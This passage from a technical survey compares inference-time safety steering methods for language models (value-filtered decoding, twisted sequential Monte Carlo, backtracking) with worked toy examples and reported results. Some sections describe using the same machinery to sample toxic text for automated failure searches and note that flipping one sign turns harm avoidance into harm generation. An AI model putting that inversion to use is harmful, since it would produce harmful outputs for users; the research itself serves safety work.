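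*TreeBoN* (2024) reports a less favourable result with the same reward model and entropy threshold. It compares different responses to a single prompt, each cut at or just before a third of its length. Cutting at the end of a segment helped slightly, but partial and final scores were still barely correlated. One prompt is limited evidence, though using only one removes the differences between prompts that can inflate a correlation.

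Entropy also may not be the best guide to where to cut. When Li and colleagues ended segments at full stops instead, the Mistral model's average reward rose from 12.2 to 13.4, but the program generated 55% more tokens. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) argue in *STARS* that a model can be confident about bad text, which keeps entropy low and delays the check, so they cut every 15 or 30 tokens. According to GPT-4o, their responses matched or beat unsteered LLaMA's on 60.2% of 300 prompts, compared with 64.5% for CARDS. Regular cuts therefore didn't improve quality, perhaps because the 32-token maximum in CARDS already limits the delay.

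However, even when a segment is complete, its score doesn't predict later harm. When the chemist promises to dictate a recipe, the sentence is complete and contains nothing harmful. A reward model could score it accurately as a finished text and still miss the harm that may follow.

### Accepted text stays

CARDS only appends text, so it cannot remove a segment after accepting it, even if later scores suggest the segment was a mistake.

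Suppose a program steers the chemist story with a score that reflects only visible harm. It accepts either opening and any middle. If the middle is dangerous, every possible ending is harmful, and the program starts redrawing endings. If each ending misses the required score by three points, CARDS discards about 72 endings on average before accepting one that is just as harmful. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* limits the number of redraws and then keeps the best candidate, which saves computation but still produces a harmful ending.

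Redrawing works only while a safe alternative is still available. To avoid harm late in the text, the program has to reject earlier segments that are likely to lead to it, so it must estimate future harm from the partial text.

### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues use such an estimate and replace the gradual acceptance rule with a fixed threshold, c. They also want to leave responses alone if they would have been safe anyway, since any change could make them less helpful or less fluent. At each step, the program does the following:

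1. It draws a token from the base model and estimates the value of the resulting prefix.
2. If the estimate is at least c, it accepts the token.
3. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more tokens and accepts the first one that reaches c.
4. If none does, it accepts the token with the highest estimate.

Tokens that reach the threshold c keep their relative probabilities, and the rest are set to zero. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, of all next-token distributions that exclude tokens below c, this one is closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence (the average log ratio between two sets of probabilities).

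The fallback in the last step breaks the rule because it accepts a token whose value is below c. With exact values, the fallback should rarely be needed, because at least one next token always has a value as high as the prefix's. In the experiments, fewer than 10% of responses used the fallback at every setting except the strictest one on HH-RLHF, where about 70% did.

### What exact values guarantee

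The filter never makes harm more likely when its values are exact. The proof works backward from the end of the response. If a prefix has a value of at least c, the values of its next tokens average at least c, and dropping those below c cannot lower that average. The same argument applies at every later step.

When each response is labeled either safe or harmful, a finished response has a value of 1 or 0, so any threshold c above 0 rejects the token that would complete a harmful response. If the values are exact and the prompt's own value is at least c, an acceptable token always exists and the program never produces a harmful response. The choice of c then doesn't affect the harm rate, only how early the program intervenes and how many safe responses it disturbs.

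Einbinder and colleagues count a safe response as disturbed if its value would have dropped below c at some point, so that the filter would have rejected one of its tokens. For a prompt whose responses are safe with probability p, they prove that

share of safe responses disturbed ≤ c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

The argument uses the ratio

S = (probability of the text so far among harmful responses) / (probability of the text so far among safe responses)

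By Bayes' rule, S equals (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p), so S is high when the value V is low. In the chemist story, 95.2% of harmful responses and 38.0% of safe ones open with A, so S is 2.51 after A. After B, S is 4.8% / 62.0%, or 0.077. The average over safe responses is 0.380 × 2.51 + 0.620 × 0.077 = 1, the same as S before the response begins. The average is always 1 because multiplying each opening's probability among safe responses by its S gives its probability among harmful ones, and those probabilities add up to 1. Among safe responses, S is therefore a martingale, just as the value is under the base model.

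A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten dollars. This follows from Ville's inequality, which holds however long the game lasts, so the bound does not get worse for longer responses. In the chemist story, a value below 0.7 means S is above 1.61, which can happen in at most 1/1.61 = 62% of safe responses.

| Threshold c | Safe responses disturbed | Bound | Harm with exact values | Harm if the estimate is blind to middles |
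|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 26.6% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 62% | 0% | 2% |

At c = 0.7, the filter excludes opening A, whose value is 0.60, and therefore also excludes the 38% of safe responses that begin with it. At c = 0.5, both openings pass, and the filter rejects only the dangerous middles, which no safe response contains. The bound holds in both cases but is far from tight.

The last column uses an estimate that is right about the openings but ignores which middle follows. The result depends heavily on the threshold c. At c = 0.5, the program lets opening A through and then misses every dangerous middle. At c = 0.7, it never uses A. Avoiding A protects it from the poor estimates for middles, as it did for greedy choice, but also rules out the safe stories that open with A.

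For a mixture of prompts, the factor (1 − p)/p in the bound averages out to the overall harm rate divided by the overall safe rate. If the base model is safe 84% of the time, as in one of the tests below, the bound is 19% at c = 0.5 and 44% at c = 0.7.

Even with exact values, the filter doesn't sample from the target distribution. At c = 0.5, it opens with A 50% of the time instead of 38%, a total variation distance of 0.12, because it doesn't adjust for the fact that 60% of middles pass after A and 98% pass after B. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) shows how to estimate such acceptance rates without bias by counting rejections. A method that carries several drafts can use these estimates to correct the imbalance.

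### Calibration when the values are estimates

The bound relies on the martingale property, which an estimated value may not have. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold c by experiment, using conformal risk control. The base model answers 1,000 held-out prompts without steering, and the program records the lowest estimated value that each safe response reaches. It then chooses the highest c that leaves few enough of these minimums below it. With 860 safe responses and a target of 5%, for example, 42 minimums may fall below c, so c is the 43rd-lowest. If new prompts are similar to the held-out ones, the filter will disturb at most 5% of safe responses on average.

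This guarantee holds for any score, even a poor one or one that isn't a probability. That is useful here because the estimates come from a probe whose scores are distorted. Its training gave unsafe responses a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3, which by itself would turn a true value of 0.9 into a score of about 0.79. A calibrated threshold can compensate for any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but token reweighting can't, because it uses their numerical values.

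Calibration does not guarantee low harm, though. With the estimate that ignores middles, 38% of safe responses have a minimum of 0.60 and the rest have 0.98. A target of 5% sets c at 0.60, which blocks nothing and leaves harm at 21%. A target of 40% sets c at 0.98, which excludes opening A and reduces harm to 2%. In both cases, the share of safe responses blocked stays within the target.

### How well the filter worked

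Einbinder and colleagues tested three base models, from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, on HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. They trained the probe on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 responses each. The four baselines were ordinary sampling, ARGS, Controlled Decoding and a version of CARDS that redraws single tokens. The three steering baselines used the same value estimates as the filter, so the experiment compares decision rules rather than scores. It provides little evidence about the benefits of segments, because the CARDS baseline redraws single tokens.

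These are the filter's results on two of the datasets:

| Target for safe responses disturbed | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Unchanged, HH-RLHF | Harmless, BeaverTails | Unchanged, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% | 86.5% | 85% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 64% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 44% | 90% | 48% |
| 65% | 96% | 31% | 92.5% | 31% |
| 85% | 96% | 13% | 95% | 15% |

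The filter can prevent more than half of the harmful responses on HH-RLHF, but only at settings where it also changes more than half of all responses. At the 5% target it had no measurable effect on harm (the standard errors are two to three points).

The harm rate stayed where it was even though the filter intervened in roughly three quarters of the responses that would have been unsafe. On BeaverTails, 14% of responses would have been unsafe without the filter. If the filter changed 5% of the safe responses, about 82% of all responses were both safe and unchanged. Since 85% were unchanged in total, only about 3% were unsafe and unchanged. A likely explanation is that a low threshold rejects a token only once harm is already very likely, and by then the replacement often leads to harm as well.

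An intervention can also make a safe response harmful. In one published example, the unsteered model declined to explain how to make drug paraphernalia. With the filter, the model first called the practice illegal and unethical, and the filter accepted every token of that opening. The model then described how to make the paraphernalia.

At similar levels of safety, the filter kept responses much closer in meaning to the unsteered ones than the three steering baselines did. For a given level of safety, its responses were about as helpful or somewhat more helpful on two datasets, but it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

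### Thresholds against exponential weights

Controlled Decoding multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ × estimated value), so every error in the estimates changes the output a little. With a threshold, an error changes the output only if it moves a token's estimated value across the threshold c. Einbinder and colleagues worked out the worst case for each rule when no estimate is wrong by more than η.

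If the value estimates are off by at most η, the next-token distribution under the exponential weight moves by a total variation distance of at most tanh(λη/2). For η = 0.1, this bound is 0.01 at λ = 0.2, 0.05 at λ = 1 and 0.46 at λ = 10. Under the threshold, the same errors have no effect if no token's true value lies within 0.1 of c. But if acceptable tokens have 60% of the base probability, half of that belongs to tokens just above c, and the estimates wrongly place those tokens below c, the distribution moves by 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

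A threshold is therefore less sensitive to errors than a strong exponential weight when values are either clearly good or clearly bad. It does worse when many tokens have values close to c. In the chemist story with c = 0.6, an error of 0.01 in the value of opening A can change how often the filter uses A from half the time to never. Errors have little effect under a weak exponential weight, but only because it doesn't steer much.

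Einbinder and colleagues also argue that the filter chooses tokens with higher true values when errors push the estimates towards and past the threshold. They checked this with 50 artificial tokens and five different base distributions. The filter did better in all ten settings they tabulated, but its lead disappeared when they increased the errors to about 0.32 for one of the distributions. The comparison also favoured the filter, because it requires every token to reach c, while they set λ so that the tokens reach c only on average. In four of the five distributions, the filter's lead shrank as the errors grew from 0.05 to 0.20, for example from 0.24 to 0.19. In the fifth, where most of the probability was near the threshold, the filter should have rejected 86% of the tokens it chose when the errors were 0.10, compared with 27% for random errors of the same size.

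The test with real models leaves a similar doubt. Einbinder and colleagues added fresh random noise to the estimates at every token and measured the share of harmless responses:

| Dataset | Filter, no added noise | Filter, noise equal to the usual spread | Filter, twice the usual spread | Controlled Decoding, no added noise | Controlled Decoding, twice the usual spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
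| HH-RLHF | 93.5% | 92.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.5% | 85% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 92.5% | 89% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87% |

The filter did better than Controlled Decoding in 14 of the 15 comparisons across all noise levels, but it was already ahead without any noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it lost 8.5 points at the middle noise level, more than Controlled Decoding lost anywhere. The results show that the filter still works with noisy estimates, but not that noise harms it less than it harms Controlled Decoding, which ran at the weak setting of λ = 0.2.

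As with Controlled Decoding, errors that are independent at each token can average out over a response, but an estimator that fails to detect danger in the middle of a response repeats its mistake at every token. If it gives a prefix 0.9 when the true value is 0, the prefix passes any threshold up to 0.9, however far the other tokens are from c.

### Little evidence about late harm

Einbinder and colleagues' tests of the probe suggest that little of the harm came late in the responses, though they do not separate their results by when it appears. Using only its scores from the first quarter of each response, the probe ranked an unsafe response as riskier than a safe one 95% to 96% of the time on all three datasets. With scores from the last quarter, it did so 94% to 96% of the time. If many responses had turned harmful unexpectedly near the end, the later scores should have been clearly better.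 As with stream monitors, the probe may simply have recognised which prompts tend to get harmful answers.

On HH-RLHF, the probe was more accurate for the shortest quarter of responses (98.5%) than for the rest (91% to 92%). Even the longest responses had only about 2,000 characters. The probe's training penalised sudden changes in the score between neighbouring tokens. This reduces noise, but it could make the score less sensitive to a single sentence that determines the outcome.

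The results also leave out any harm that the Llama judge missed, because it labelled both the training responses and the steered ones. The researchers checked 280 of its labels by hand and agreed with 256, but they did not look separately at harm that comes after a long harmless passage.

### Comparison with choosing among whole responses

The experiments also leave out best-of-N, which other work suggests is a strong competitor. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) score a response by its reward minus λ times its cost, a measure of harm. They calibrate λ on a small set of prompts to keep the average cost within a set limit. This controls measured harm, whereas Einbinder and colleagues calibrate to control how much safe responses are disturbed. The theory behind the calibration of λ applies only to whole responses, so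 using the same λ to steer token by token is a heuristic.

Chittepu and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. According to separate reward and cost models, best-of-N with the calibrated score gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that leave the weights unchanged. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q, the version of Controlled Decoding that learns from its own next-step estimates, all made responses more harmless but less helpful than the unsteered model's. CD-Q did much better when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and was the strongest of the three, which supports using a learned value instead of a reward model designed for finished text. They did not test value-filtered decoding.

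A simpler alternative would be to run the judge on each finished response and redraw it once if the judge classifies it as unsafe. Responses classified as safe would stay unchanged. On HH-RLHF, 16% of unsteered responses were harmful. Redrawing would cut this to 0.16², or 2.6%, if every prompt carried the same risk, but it would not reduce harm at all if the harm came only from prompts that always lead to it. The true figure lies between these two. The user would also have to wait for the complete response.

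## Twisted sequential Monte Carlo: carrying several drafts and correcting their weights

Best-of-N uses as much computation on a draft that went wrong in its first sentence as on a good one. CARDS and value-filtered decoding act earlier, but they follow a single draft, and a bad choice that scores well enough to be accepted stays in the text. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), also known as particle filtering, carries several drafts, called particles. During writing, it copies the drafts that look promising and drops those that don't. Like best-of-N, it also applies the judge to the finished responses.

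Zhao and colleagues applied twisted SMC, a version of sequential Monte Carlo, to language models in 2024. A twist is the function of the prefix that sets a particle's weight before the response is finished. Earlier work on language models had used twists that looked at most a few tokens ahead. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to compute the twists, for goals that depend only on the finished response.

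### Extending, weighting and resampling

With K particles, the program repeats three steps for every token:

1. It extends each particle by one token, drawn from a next-token distribution called the proposal. This can be the base model or something better informed.
2. It gives each particle a weight.
3. It resamples, drawing K times from the particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. A particle with a high weight may be copied several times, and one with a low weight may disappear.

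The weight is

weight = p(token | prefix) / q(token | prefix) × twist(prefix + token) / twist(prefix)

where p is the base model, q is the proposal, and the twist of the prompt alone is 1. If the base model is the proposal, the first ratio is 1 and the weight shows only how much the twist rose or fell. If the proposal picks a token twice as often as the base model would, the first ratio halves the weight to compensate.

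At the last token, the true final score replaces the new twist. For a harm judge, that score is 1 or 0. The program then returns one of the finished responses, each with probability proportional to its last weight.

In one run of the chemist story, the program uses four particles, the base model as proposal, and the misleading score from earlier, which gives opening A 1.0 and opening B 0.5. It resamples once, after the opening. It might draw the openings A, A, A and B, with weights 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the resampling might happen to keep one copy of each. If one of the A stories then turns harmful, the final weights are 1 for each of the two safe A stories, 0 for the harmful one, and 1 / 0.5 = 2 for the B story, so the program returns the B story half the time. The score halved B's weight relative to A's at resampling, and dividing by the same score at the end corrects for this.

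### Why the twists cancel

With the base model as proposal, the weights of one particle multiply to

(twist 1 / 1) × (twist 2 / twist 1) × … × (final score / last twist) = final score

Every twist appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. With another proposal, the product also includes p(response) / q(response). The product's average over the proposal's responses is the normalising constant, which is the sum of base probability times final score over all possible responses. Dividing by this constant makes the target probabilities add up to 1. For a safe-or-harmful label, the constant is the base model's chance of a safe response, which is 0.79 in the chemist story.

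Resampling preserves this average. A particle with weight w gets K × w / (sum of the weights) copies on average. If the program also multiplies its running estimate by the average weight, which is the sum divided by K, the particle's expected contribution is again w. The estimate is therefore

estimated constant = (average weight at step 1) × … × (average weight at the last step)

In the run above, this is 0.875 × 1 = 0.875. Over many runs the estimates average exactly 0.79, however misleading the twists and however few the particles. Bad twists only increase the spread. The one condition is that every twist before the end must be above 0, because a particle with a twist of 0 disappears and no later weight can bring it back. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) states this condition when applying the method to models that fill in masked text.

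The returned response has no such guarantee. With a single particle, the program returns whatever the proposal wrote, which is harmful 21% of the time when the proposal is the base model. With several particles, each one's chance of being returned is its weight divided by the total weight for that run. This introduces a bias, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. With the misleading score and four particles, 46% of the safe responses open with A, compared with 38% in the target, and the total variation distance is 0.08. The bias disappears as the number of particles grows, at a rate that depends on the length of the text and the quality of the twists.

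### When resampling makes things worse

With four particles, the program has nothing safe to return if all four stories end in harm. (A real service could then refuse to answer.) The table gives the chance of this happening:

| Use of the four drafts | Exact values for the openings | Misleading score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four, no score for prefixes | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| Resampling once, after the opening | 0.31% | 0.75% |
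| Drawing openings by probability × score, no resampling | 0.07% | 0.56% |

All of these are far below the harm rates for a single draft with the misleading score, which were 40% for greedy choice and 27.3% for token reweighting. The judge picks from four endings, so only one has to be safe.

However, resampling does worse than best-of-four even when the values of the openings are exact. It lowers the average particle's harm rate from 21% to 17.5%, but the particles are no longer independent. Suppose a run starts with three A openings and one B. The B story will almost certainly end safely, and one safe story is enough, yet resampling drops the B opening 18% of the time. With the misleading score, resampling leaves only A openings in 28% of all runs.

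Resampling is therefore a poor trade when safe text is common and particles are few, because it risks losing a draft that would have been good enough. Two standard refinements reduce the damage. One is to resample only when the weights have become uneven, as measured by the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

This equals K when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. In the chemist story it never falls below 3.5 after the opening, so a program that resampled only below 2 would not resample and would match best-of-four. The other refinement, systematic resampling, spaces the K draws evenly, so any particle with at least average weight survives. With exact values for the openings, it reduces the failure rate to 0.18%, slightly lower than best-of-four's.

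### Ten chances to go wrong

Resampling is much more useful when most drafts fail. Suppose a response has ten steps, and each step has a one-half chance of making every possible ending harmful. Then only one response in 1,024 is safe, and best-of-16 finds no safe response 98.4% of the time.

Now suppose 16 particles have a twist that detects each turn as soon as it happens. After every step, resampling replaces the drafts that turned with copies of those that didn't. The run fails only if all 16 turn at the same step, which has probability 1 in 65,536, so the chance of failure over ten steps is about 0.015%. Best-of-N would need about 9,000 complete responses to do as well.

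The advantage depends on how soon the twist detects a turn. If it detects turns only after every second step, a particle has a one-in-four chance of getting through each pair of steps, and the failure rate rises steeply:

| When turns become visible to the twist | No safe response among 16 |
|---|---|
| After every step | 0.015% |
| After every second step | 4.9% |
| After every fifth step | 84% |
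| Only at the end | 98.4% |

In the last row, the weights are equal until the judge reads the finished responses, so the method falls back to best-of-16. It can do slightly worse if the program resamples at every step even when the weights are equal, because it then copies and drops drafts at random. Carrying several drafts doesn't make up for a score that can't predict late harm, but it limits the loss to little more than the benefit early resampling would have brought.

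Best-of-16 also gives an unbiased estimate of the safe share, but that estimate is nearly always zero. Its typical error (one standard deviation) is eight times the true share of 1 in 1,024. With the twist that detects every turn immediately, the typical error is 0.9 times the true share.

### The best twist and the proposal that follows from it

The best twist is the value of the prefix, up to a constant. For graded scores, this value is the average final score over the base model's continuations. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes this choice as minimising variance, and notes that developers have to design or learn a substitute because the exact average is generally infeasible to compute. A hand-written twist can work for grammar, where a prefix may already break a rule that no continuation can repair, but designers have no such rule for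 harm that appears late in the text.

A good twist can also improve the proposal. Zhao and colleagues prove that the next weight varies least if the program draws each token with probability proportional to

p(token | prefix) × twist(prefix + token)

They call this the twist-induced proposal. It is a form of token reweighting, and if the twist is an estimated value, it is the rule that FUDGE uses. The particle's weight then becomes

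weight = (sum over next tokens of p(token | prefix) × twist(prefix + token)) / twist(prefix)

which is the same whichever token the program draws. With exact values, the numerator equals the denominator because of the recursion that values obey. Every particle therefore has the same weight, and there is nothing for resampling to correct. With imperfect twists, the weights differ by exactly the one-step consistency error, expressed as a ratio. FUDGE ignores this error, whereas SMC uses it to decide which drafts to copy.

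This proposal explains the last row of the four-draft table. With exact values for the openings, the program draws A 38% of the time, and each story then ends in harm with a probability of 16.4%. The score improves the drafts but leaves them independent of one another, so all four end in harm 0.07% of the time.

The proposal needs a twist for every possible next token. Zhao and colleagues get these from a small network on top of the base model, or in some experiments from a separate model that roughly doubles the computation for each token. Running the judge on every possible last token would take too much computation, so the program uses a learned twist instead when it draws that token. The last weight then corrects for the difference between the twist and the judge.

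The same weights could correct value-filtered decoding, which at a threshold of 0.5 opens the chemist story with A too often. In an SMC program, a draft's weight at the middle would be the share of middles that pass the filter, which is 0.60 for drafts that opened with A and 0.98 for those that opened with B. With many particles, resampling by these weights restores A's share to 38%.

In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem with ordinary resampling to dividing by the total weight. This makes a draft's survival depend on which other drafts are in the run, so even with perfect twists the number of drafts must grow with the length of the text. Their alternative picks one of the current drafts at random, extends it, and accepts the result with a probability proportional to the new twist divided by the old one, repeating until it has accepted enough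 drafts. For the openings of the chemist story, it would give the same 0.07% as the twist-induced proposal and take about 1.24 draws per accepted opening.

### Learning twists by contrast

Zhao and colleagues train the twists with a method called contrastive twist learning. It raises the twists of positive examples, which are the beginnings of responses from the target distribution, and lowers those of negative examples, which are prefixes from the distribution that the current twists imply. In that distribution, a prefix's probability is proportional to its base probability times its twist. Once the positive and negative examples have the same distribution, the changes cancel on average and the twists are correct.

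In the chemist story, 38% of the positive examples open with A, but 67% of the negative examples do when the misleading score is the current twist. Training therefore lowers the twist of A and raises that of B until 38% of the negative examples also open with A.

Positive examples are easy to find if the base model often produces target text. If it doesn't, the program approximates them by writing a batch of complete responses and weighting each by its true final score. It then trains on every prefix of each response, using that response's weight. As the twists improve, the batches contain more target text. The method minimises a divergence that heavily penalises giving target text too little probability. Zhao and colleagues hope this will prevent poor early twists from discarding prefixes that would have turned out well.

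Final-label regression with a squared error, as in Controlled Decoding, does little to correct a small absolute error, even one that is several times the true value. The contrastive method compares how often prefixes appear in two sets of examples, so it responds to relative errors, which is an advantage when the target is rare. But when 99% of responses are safe and the target is safe text, the two sets are almost the same, so there is very little difference to learn from.

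For steering, training the twist on harmful text may therefore be better. If the target is harmful responses, the best twist is proportional to the probability of a harmful ending, which is the prefix's future harm. A developer could scale the twist so that its average over the base model's prefixes equals the base model's overall harm rate, then subtract it from 1 to get the value. The forecasting problem is the same whether the goal is harmless or harmful text, and Zhao and colleagues warn that changing one sign turns a method for sampling harmless text into one for sampling harmful text.

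### Measuring the distance from the target

Comparing a method's output with its target is difficult because the target's probabilities involve an unknown normalising constant. SMC provides bounds on that constant, which can also be used to bound how far the returned responses are from the target.

The lower bound works because the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average. If half the runs estimate 0.1 and half 0.3, the estimates average 0.2, but the average of their logarithms is the logarithm of about 0.17. For the upper bound, the program starts with one exact sample from the target and forces it to survive every resampling, while the other particles proceed as usual. Guaranteeing one good particle raises the average logarithm above the true one.

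Zhao and colleagues prove that the gap between the two bounds is at least the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the distribution of returned responses and the target. A small gap therefore guarantees accurate sampling. If the gap is 0.1, for example, the total variation distance is at most 0.16.

The upper bound needs exact samples, which can take a great deal of compute to obtain when the target is rare. For ordinary safety steering they would take little, because a program can draw responses until the judge accepts one. Developers could therefore use the bounds to check how well a steering method reproduces the base model's safe responses, although the check would be only as accurate as the judge.

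### Sampling toxic stories

In their harm experiments, Zhao and colleagues used the method to find undesirable text rather than avoid it, which they consider a useful part of safety training and of automated searches for failures. The base model had 33 million parameters and wrote simple children's stories, each beginning with "Once upon a time, there was a".

The first test looked for ten-token continuations that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by ordinary sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and choosing among complete responses from the base model generally found none. SMC with learned twists and the base model as proposal found them, and with enough particles the upper and lower bounds almost met. The twist-induced proposal achieved this with orders of magnitude fewer particles. With that proposal, resampling neither helped nor hurt,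 as expected if the twists were nearly consistent from one step to the next.

Training took 5,000 updates with 1,000 samples each, or 5 million short texts. If ordinary sampling took 250,000 attempts to find a toxic continuation, 5 million attempts would have produced about 20 of them. The trained twists can keep producing more, but only for one prompt. A service would need twists that work for new prompts.

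A second set of tests compared ways of training a twist or a proposal. The figures below are KL divergences from the target to the text each method writes as a single draft, without resampling or a final choice among drafts. A figure of 1.07 means that typical target text is about a third as likely under the method as under the target.

| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in a passage |
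|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Twists trained on the next step's twists | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| SIXO: twists that separate target text from base-model text | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE: final labels | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| DPG: a proposal that imitates target text | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| PPO: a proposal trained by reinforcement learning | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

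Contrastive learning did best on toxic stories and reviews, though its lead over DPG on the stories was within the margin of error. FUDGE did worst on filling in a passage and roughly tied with SIXO for last on toxic stories.

Filling in a passage resembles the problem of late harm most closely, because success depends entirely on text that comes afterwards. The model had to write 15 tokens that lead naturally to a given 10-token continuation. Even the best method gave typical target text less than a hundredth of the probability it should have had. The divergence for contrastive learning was 8.87, compared with 0.25 when the model had only two tokens to write and one to lead up to. That increase is far more than the extra length alone would suggest, though a ten-token continuation is also a much more specific goal than a single token. One network also had to learn the twists for every possible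 continuation, whereas a harm predictor forecasts only one kind of outcome.

These texts have at most 20 tokens, so none of the tests shows whether a twist can predict harm hundreds of tokens away. Zhao and colleagues published one longer story, written for a target that favours high toxicity ratings more strongly. In it, a girl who sucks her thumb gets it stuck in her shoe and has to go to hospital. The classifier rated the story about 88% likely to be toxic, probably because of words such as "suck" and "hurt", and good sampling reproduces such mistakes along with the classifier's correct ratings.

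### Self-distillation when the target is rare

Approximate positive examples require at least one response in the batch with a final score above 0. In the test with the 99% threshold, training had no signal until the program drew a sufficiently toxic continuation by chance. At a rate of one success in 250,000 attempts, batches of 1,000 would take about 250 updates to produce the first success.

In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) address this problem by moving the base model towards the target in stages. They used the same story model and classifier, but multiplied each story's base probability by the tenth power of its toxicity rating. Ordinary rejection sampling accepted 0.06% of stories for this target, compared with 0.99% when the multiplier was the rating itself.

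Their procedure first trains twists in the usual way. It then uses twisted SMC to write a set of stories, fine-tunes the base model on them, and trains new twists for the fine-tuned model. To keep the original target, it replaces the final score by

new final score = original probability × original score / new probability

where the probabilities are those of the whole story under the original and the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning makes a story five times more likely, its score falls by a factor of five.

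The first round reduced the divergence from the target to the twist-induced proposal from 7.97 to 7.03, making typical target stories about 2.6 times more likely, and the second reduced it only to 7.02. With a single draft, the proposal still gave these stories about a thousandth of their probability under the target. The full method, which chooses among 50 particles, came closer to the toxicity and variety of exact target samples in each round. It also beat two standard ways of fine-tuning the model directly, and the refined versions needed fewer particles.

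The correction to the final score can reweight only the stories the program still generates. If the first round misses one kind of target story, fine-tuning makes that kind even rarer, and later rounds may never generate it. The method also loses one advantage of decoding-time steering, because the text comes from a fine-tuned model instead of the original.

In ordinary safety steering, most responses are already safe, so positive examples are plentiful. Self-distillation would be more relevant to prompts that the base model nearly always answers harmfully. It could also help train a twist to predict rare harm, a task that the toxic-story experiments resemble more closely.

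*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea to change the model itself. The researchers use a modified form of contrastive twist learning to train a second model to write responses that a reward model scores badly. They then train the main model to make those responses less likely. In tests with models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, the method generally gave a better balance between average reward and the rate of very bad responses than ordinary reinforcement learning did. It also appeared to make the models harder to attack, though that test used only ten prompts. The researchers warn that a scaled-up version of the second model could do harm if it were leaked or stolen.

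### Evidence from safety and mathematics in 2026

The 2026 safety results of Einbinder and colleagues also rely on estimated values, but value-filtered decoding carries only one draft. The results therefore show that such values can reduce harm, but not whether resampling would reduce it further.

The best comparison of SMC with best-of-N comes from mathematics. Golowich and colleagues steered a small model with an existing scorer for partial solutions, and ran each method 100 times on each of 500 problems. Both methods used 32 drafts and returned the one with the highest final score. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, so its higher average did not come from large gains on a few problems and losses on the rest.

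Golowich and colleagues varied the twists on ten of the problems by making the scorer's judgements sharper or softer, then estimated how far the resulting distributions were from the target. Unexpectedly, larger distances often went with higher accuracy. The researchers suspect that sharper scores remove wrong solutions more effectively but also remove some kinds of right ones. If the same is true of harm, a developer who wants any one safe response might prefer twists that penalise risk more severely than the exact value would.

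SMC may also suit mathematics better than safety, because mathematical mistakes often show early. That case matches the first row of the table for the ten-step example, while harm that appears late is closer to the last row.

### Particles that become copies of one another

Every resampling step replaces some drafts with copies of others, so the drafts increasingly share the same beginning. In the ten-step example with a perfect twist, about half of the 16 drafts disappear at each step. By the end, any two drafts have a 73% chance of descending from the same first step. This doesn't matter for someone who needs one safe response, but the 16 drafts offer far less choice than 16 independent responses. If the twists were wrong early on, the judge may have only variants of one bad draft to choose from.

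It also affects what a service can show while the model writes. Any draft might still be discarded, so the service can safely display only the text that all the drafts share.

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to restore variety after resampling. The method generates text in blocks, scores the text so far, and resamples when the effective sample size is low. It then proposes rewriting the last few blocks of low-scoring copies. To decide whether to accept a rewrite, it samples continuations of the old and new versions and compares how promising they are. This estimates the best twist without training a network. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method solved 87.8% of the problems in a standard programming test and 78.4% in a mathematics test, beating best-of-N and earlier SMC methods.

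Sampled continuations would have the weaknesses described earlier when used to estimate harm, and using them directly as twists would add another problem. If only 5% of a prefix's continuations are safe, a sample of eight will contain no safe ones 66% of the time. The estimated twist is then 0, so the program drops the draft permanently, which breaks the condition for an unbiased estimate.

The rewriting step also can revise only the last few blocks. If all the particles of the chemist story open with A, the step can replace a dangerous middle with a harmless one, but it cannot bring back opening B once the opening is further back than those blocks.

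## Going back when the warning comes late: sampling with backtracking

Unlike the particle methods, a program that deletes text as well as writing it can always return to the start and choose a different opening. Rohatgi and colleagues published such a method, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), in October 2025. It keeps a single draft and corrects two failures of token reweighting, which they demonstrate with small examples.

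### Small errors that add up

One example reuses the toy case in which a response must avoid the letter c. In the target, the other two letters, a and b, are equally common. Suppose the estimated value is exact, except that it is too high by a fraction ε whenever the latest letter is an a. Token reweighting then never writes a c, but it picks a with probability

(1 + ε) / (2 + ε)

For an error of 10%, this is 52.4% instead of 50%. The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length of the response, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target therefore grows at least in proportion to ε times the square root of the length, until it levels off near 1. With a 10% error, the distances are approximately:

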